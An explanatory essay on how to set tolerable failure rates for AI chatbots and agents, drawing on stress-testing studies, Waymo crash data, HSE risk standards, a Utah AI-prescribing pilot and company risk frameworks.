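An agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task, and a single wrong action can spoil the result. If each of n actions fails independently with probability f, the chance that the task includes a failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula used for repeated false alarms. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per action, about 2% of 200-action tasks include a failure. A company running 1,000 such tasks a day would have about 20 with a failure. Reducing the share to one task in 10,000 would require a failure rate of about 1 in 2 million per action.

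At the same failure rate per action, longer tasks are more likely to include a failure. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, a failure occurs in 0.1% of tasks with ten actions and in 18% of tasks with 2,000. A limit per action that is strict enough today may be too loose once customers trust the agent with longer projects, so it is better to set the limit per task.

Most actions, such as opening a file, can do little damage. If only five of the 200 actions could do lasting harm, for example by deleting data or sending money, the chance that one of those five fails is about 1 in 2,000. The developer could set a stricter limit for these actions alone, which would take much less work than making every action 100 times more reliable. Failures within a task also tend to have a common cause. An agent that misunderstands which folder to clean up may delete 50 files in a row. As a result, fewer tasks go wrong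 than the formula predicts, but those that do may go badly wrong.

### Counting failures by severity

These limits mean little until the developer defines a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent 90 dangerous requests, 100 times each, to two small open models, Google's Gemma 3N and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. An AI judge labeled the answers, and Broadwater counted the failures under three definitions.

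| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | gpt-oss-20b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Also other answers where the model should have refused | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma has a higher failure rate under every definition, but the gap ranges from 2.5-fold to 11-fold. Counting gibberish as well as harmful answers makes gpt-oss-20b's failure rate about six times as high, although gibberish is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. A company could therefore make its limit about six times stricter or looser by changing what it counts as a failure, even if the number stayed the same.

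Even under a fixed definition of failure, two models with the same failure rate can differ in how severe their failures are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) gave 10,000 factual questions, some of them traps, to 21 open models. Answers were scored from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong. In Wang's fitted curves for the more serious errors, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral.

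Wang found clear differences of this kind in 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models, all with similar error rates. That number is uncertain, because only 31 pairs differed clearly when AI judges scored the answers, and the fitted curves depend heavily on where the fitting starts. But simply counting the errors that scored 3 or more also gave significant differences in 58 pairs. The study left out proprietary models and models that reason at length before answering, so it can't show how large the differences are among today's leading chatbots.

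Severe errors are rare, and Wang could not reliably predict them from minor ones, which are plentiful. Errors on easy questions predicted severe errors on hard ones to within a factor of 1.5 for four models, but the prediction was too low for the other 17. One reason may be that severe errors are of a different kind. Among the errors that human raters examined, 39% of the most severe were inventions, while none of the mildest were. Of the mildest, 71% were facts recalled wrongly. So a developer needs to set a limit for each level of severity, as the FAA does, and measure the error rate at each level separately.

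### Fixed ceilings

All these calculations start with a number of tolerated harms, and people disagree about how to choose it. Suppose a chatbot's medical answers save 5,000 lives a year by sending people to hospital in time, and cost 500 by reassuring people who should have gone. (Both figures are invented.)

One option is a fixed ceiling on deaths. It protects people who would otherwise die for the benefit of others, and it is easy to state. Koessler and colleagues also point out that if a company sets its limit in advance, it can't look at the estimated risk and then decide that this level is acceptable.

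The result depends on which ceiling the regulator picks. A ceiling of 10 deaths a year would force the chatbot off the market, and 4,500 more people would die each year. HSE's ceiling of 1 in a million per person would allow 1,200 deaths among 1.2 billion users, so the chatbot could stay on the market. Neither ceiling takes the 5,000 saved lives into account.

A company close to its risk ceiling may also find it easier to lower its estimate of the risk than to lower the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors each estimate the likelihood of one step on the way to a harm, so that nobody can manipulate the overall estimate. That would help, but the estimates would still depend on judgment wherever data are scarce.

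### Safer than a person

Another standard is to accept an AI system if it does less harm than the people it replaces. The best evidence on this comes from driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared more than 270 million miles driven by its cars through June 2026 with a benchmark for human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, or 841 fewer. That works out to about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers.

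Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55. This implies about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three over this distance.

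The comparison applies only where the cars drive, which is on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police, but it did worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025, so the sample there was probably small. Still, a system that does better than people on average can do worse than them in a particular city.

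This standard is appealing because refusing a safer driver means accepting more injuries, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot. Police and insurers record many crashes no matter who was driving, but nobody keeps a similar record of bad medical advice from websites, relatives and doctors. The alternative to the chatbot also varies between users, from a doctor's appointment tomorrow to no advice at all.

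A company might instead compare its system with a competitor's, arguing that users would otherwise use that one. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then justify recklessness by expecting the others to be reckless.

An AI system can make fewer mistakes per use than a person and still cause more harm in total. If it makes a fifth as many mistakes per use, but people use it ten times as often, it makes twice as many mistakes overall. The extra use may do enough good to justify those mistakes, but we can't tell that from comparing its failure rate with a person's.

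### More good than harm

A third approach is to weigh the benefits against the harms directly. HSE gives the example of electricity, which killed roughly one person in a million each year but saved many more by running life-support machines and heating homes. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that saves 5,000 lives and causes 500 deaths is well worth having.

However, the people saved and the people killed are different people, and those who die may not have agreed to the risk. Weighing benefits against harms also sets no upper limit on the harm, as HSE points out, so a large enough benefit could justify exposing a small group to extreme danger. And if a company could cheaply prevent 300 of the 500 deaths, saving 5,000 lives would not excuse its failure to do so. ALARP addresses this last problem by requiring cheap precautions even when the benefits already outweigh the harms.

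The benefits of AI are also hard to measure. According to Koessler and colleagues, shipping regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit justifies one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery and would count as a benefit the money a company earns by keeping lonely people talking.

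HSE combines these ideas by setting a ceiling on risk and weighing costs against benefits below it. That seems the most sensible model for ordinary AI failures. The ceiling would limit each user's risk, and ALARP would continue to reduce the total risk. Comparing AI with humans could show whether a proposed limit is realistic.

### Catastrophes

Some people hold that no rate of catastrophic failures, such as an AI system helping someone cause a deadly epidemic, is acceptable. Their best argument is that society can't learn from such a disaster by trial and error, or compensate the victims out of the benefits. HSE takes a similar view of hazards whose consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

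Taken literally, this standard would rule out almost every powerful technology, because nobody can prove that a probability is zero. But a numerical limit would be hard to verify too. Suppose a regulator took HSE's limit for disasters at industrial sites, one accident killing 50 or more people per 5,000 years, and applied it to a chatbot with a billion interactions a day. Assume safeguards miss 10% of dangerous answers, and one in 10,000 of those they miss leads to an attack that kills 50 or more people. The highest tolerable rate of dangerous answers would then be about 1 in 18 billion. Showing that the chatbot met this limit would take about 55 billion trials without a dangerous answer, and the estimate of one in 10,000 would still be a guess.

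Aircraft engineers avoid the need for a billion hours of testing by measuring the failure rates of separate parts and designing the aircraft so that several must fail together before it crashes. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

An AI developer could likewise adopt a rule that no single wrong answer or action should be enough to cause a catastrophe. An agent that manages a power grid, for instance, might need approval from a separate system to disconnect more than one district. The calculation works only if the barriers fail independently, and a second copy of the same model would probably share many of the first one's errors. A hard limit in ordinary software, or a delay that gives engineers time to step in, would be a better second barrier. If a chatbot gives out dangerous knowledge, many of the other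 barriers, such as the difficulty of getting materials, lie outside the company, and the developer can't test or control them.

### What 500 clean prescriptions would prove

Utah is testing a cautious way to deploy an AI system whose failure rate is not yet known. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

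Suppose that the reviewers find no serious errors at all, and that they would notice any that occurred.

| Patients without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance that a system that fails 1 patient in 200 gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 61% |
| 500 | about 0.6% | 8% |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | almost none |

After 100 clean cases, the system could still be making a serious error with as many as one patient in 33. After 500, it could be as many as one in 170. If the weekly sample were 20 patients (a made-up figure), another clean year would lower that limit only to about one in 510.

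That may be good enough for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should be mild and reversible. The list is Utah's main protection, and the 500 cases serve mostly to reveal a clearly bad system. If a state used the same stages for blood thinners, where a wrong dose can kill, 500 clean cases would be far too few.

### Limits for AI in late 2026

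No developer, regulator or standards body appears to have published a maximum failure rate per interaction for deployed chatbots or agents.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies didn't seem to use *risk thresholds*, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. The companies instead set *capability thresholds*, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and promised stronger safeguards for models that reached them. This still seems to be the usual approach. Capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, so they don't limit how often it fails in use.

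Governments have mostly left companies to decide what failure rate is acceptable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, but they could define these by capabilities instead of probabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has companies define their own levels of risk and justify which ones they accept, but doesn't set a failure rate.

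xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, came closest to setting a numerical limit. Its August 2025 risk framework set a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons. The failure rate per interaction therefore depends on how common such requests are. If one interaction in a million is a restricted request, a chatbot with a billion interactions a day could answer nearly 50 of these requests a day and still meet the target. If one in 10,000 is, it could answer nearly 5,000.

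Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, but not yet as a strict rule for releasing a model, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. This is a good reason for caution about catastrophes, which have little or no track record, but a much weaker reason for having no limit on common failures. OpenAI has shown that it can forecast how often a new model will misbehave and check the forecasts after release. It could publish a limit next to each forecast and say what it will do if the actual rate exceeds the limit.
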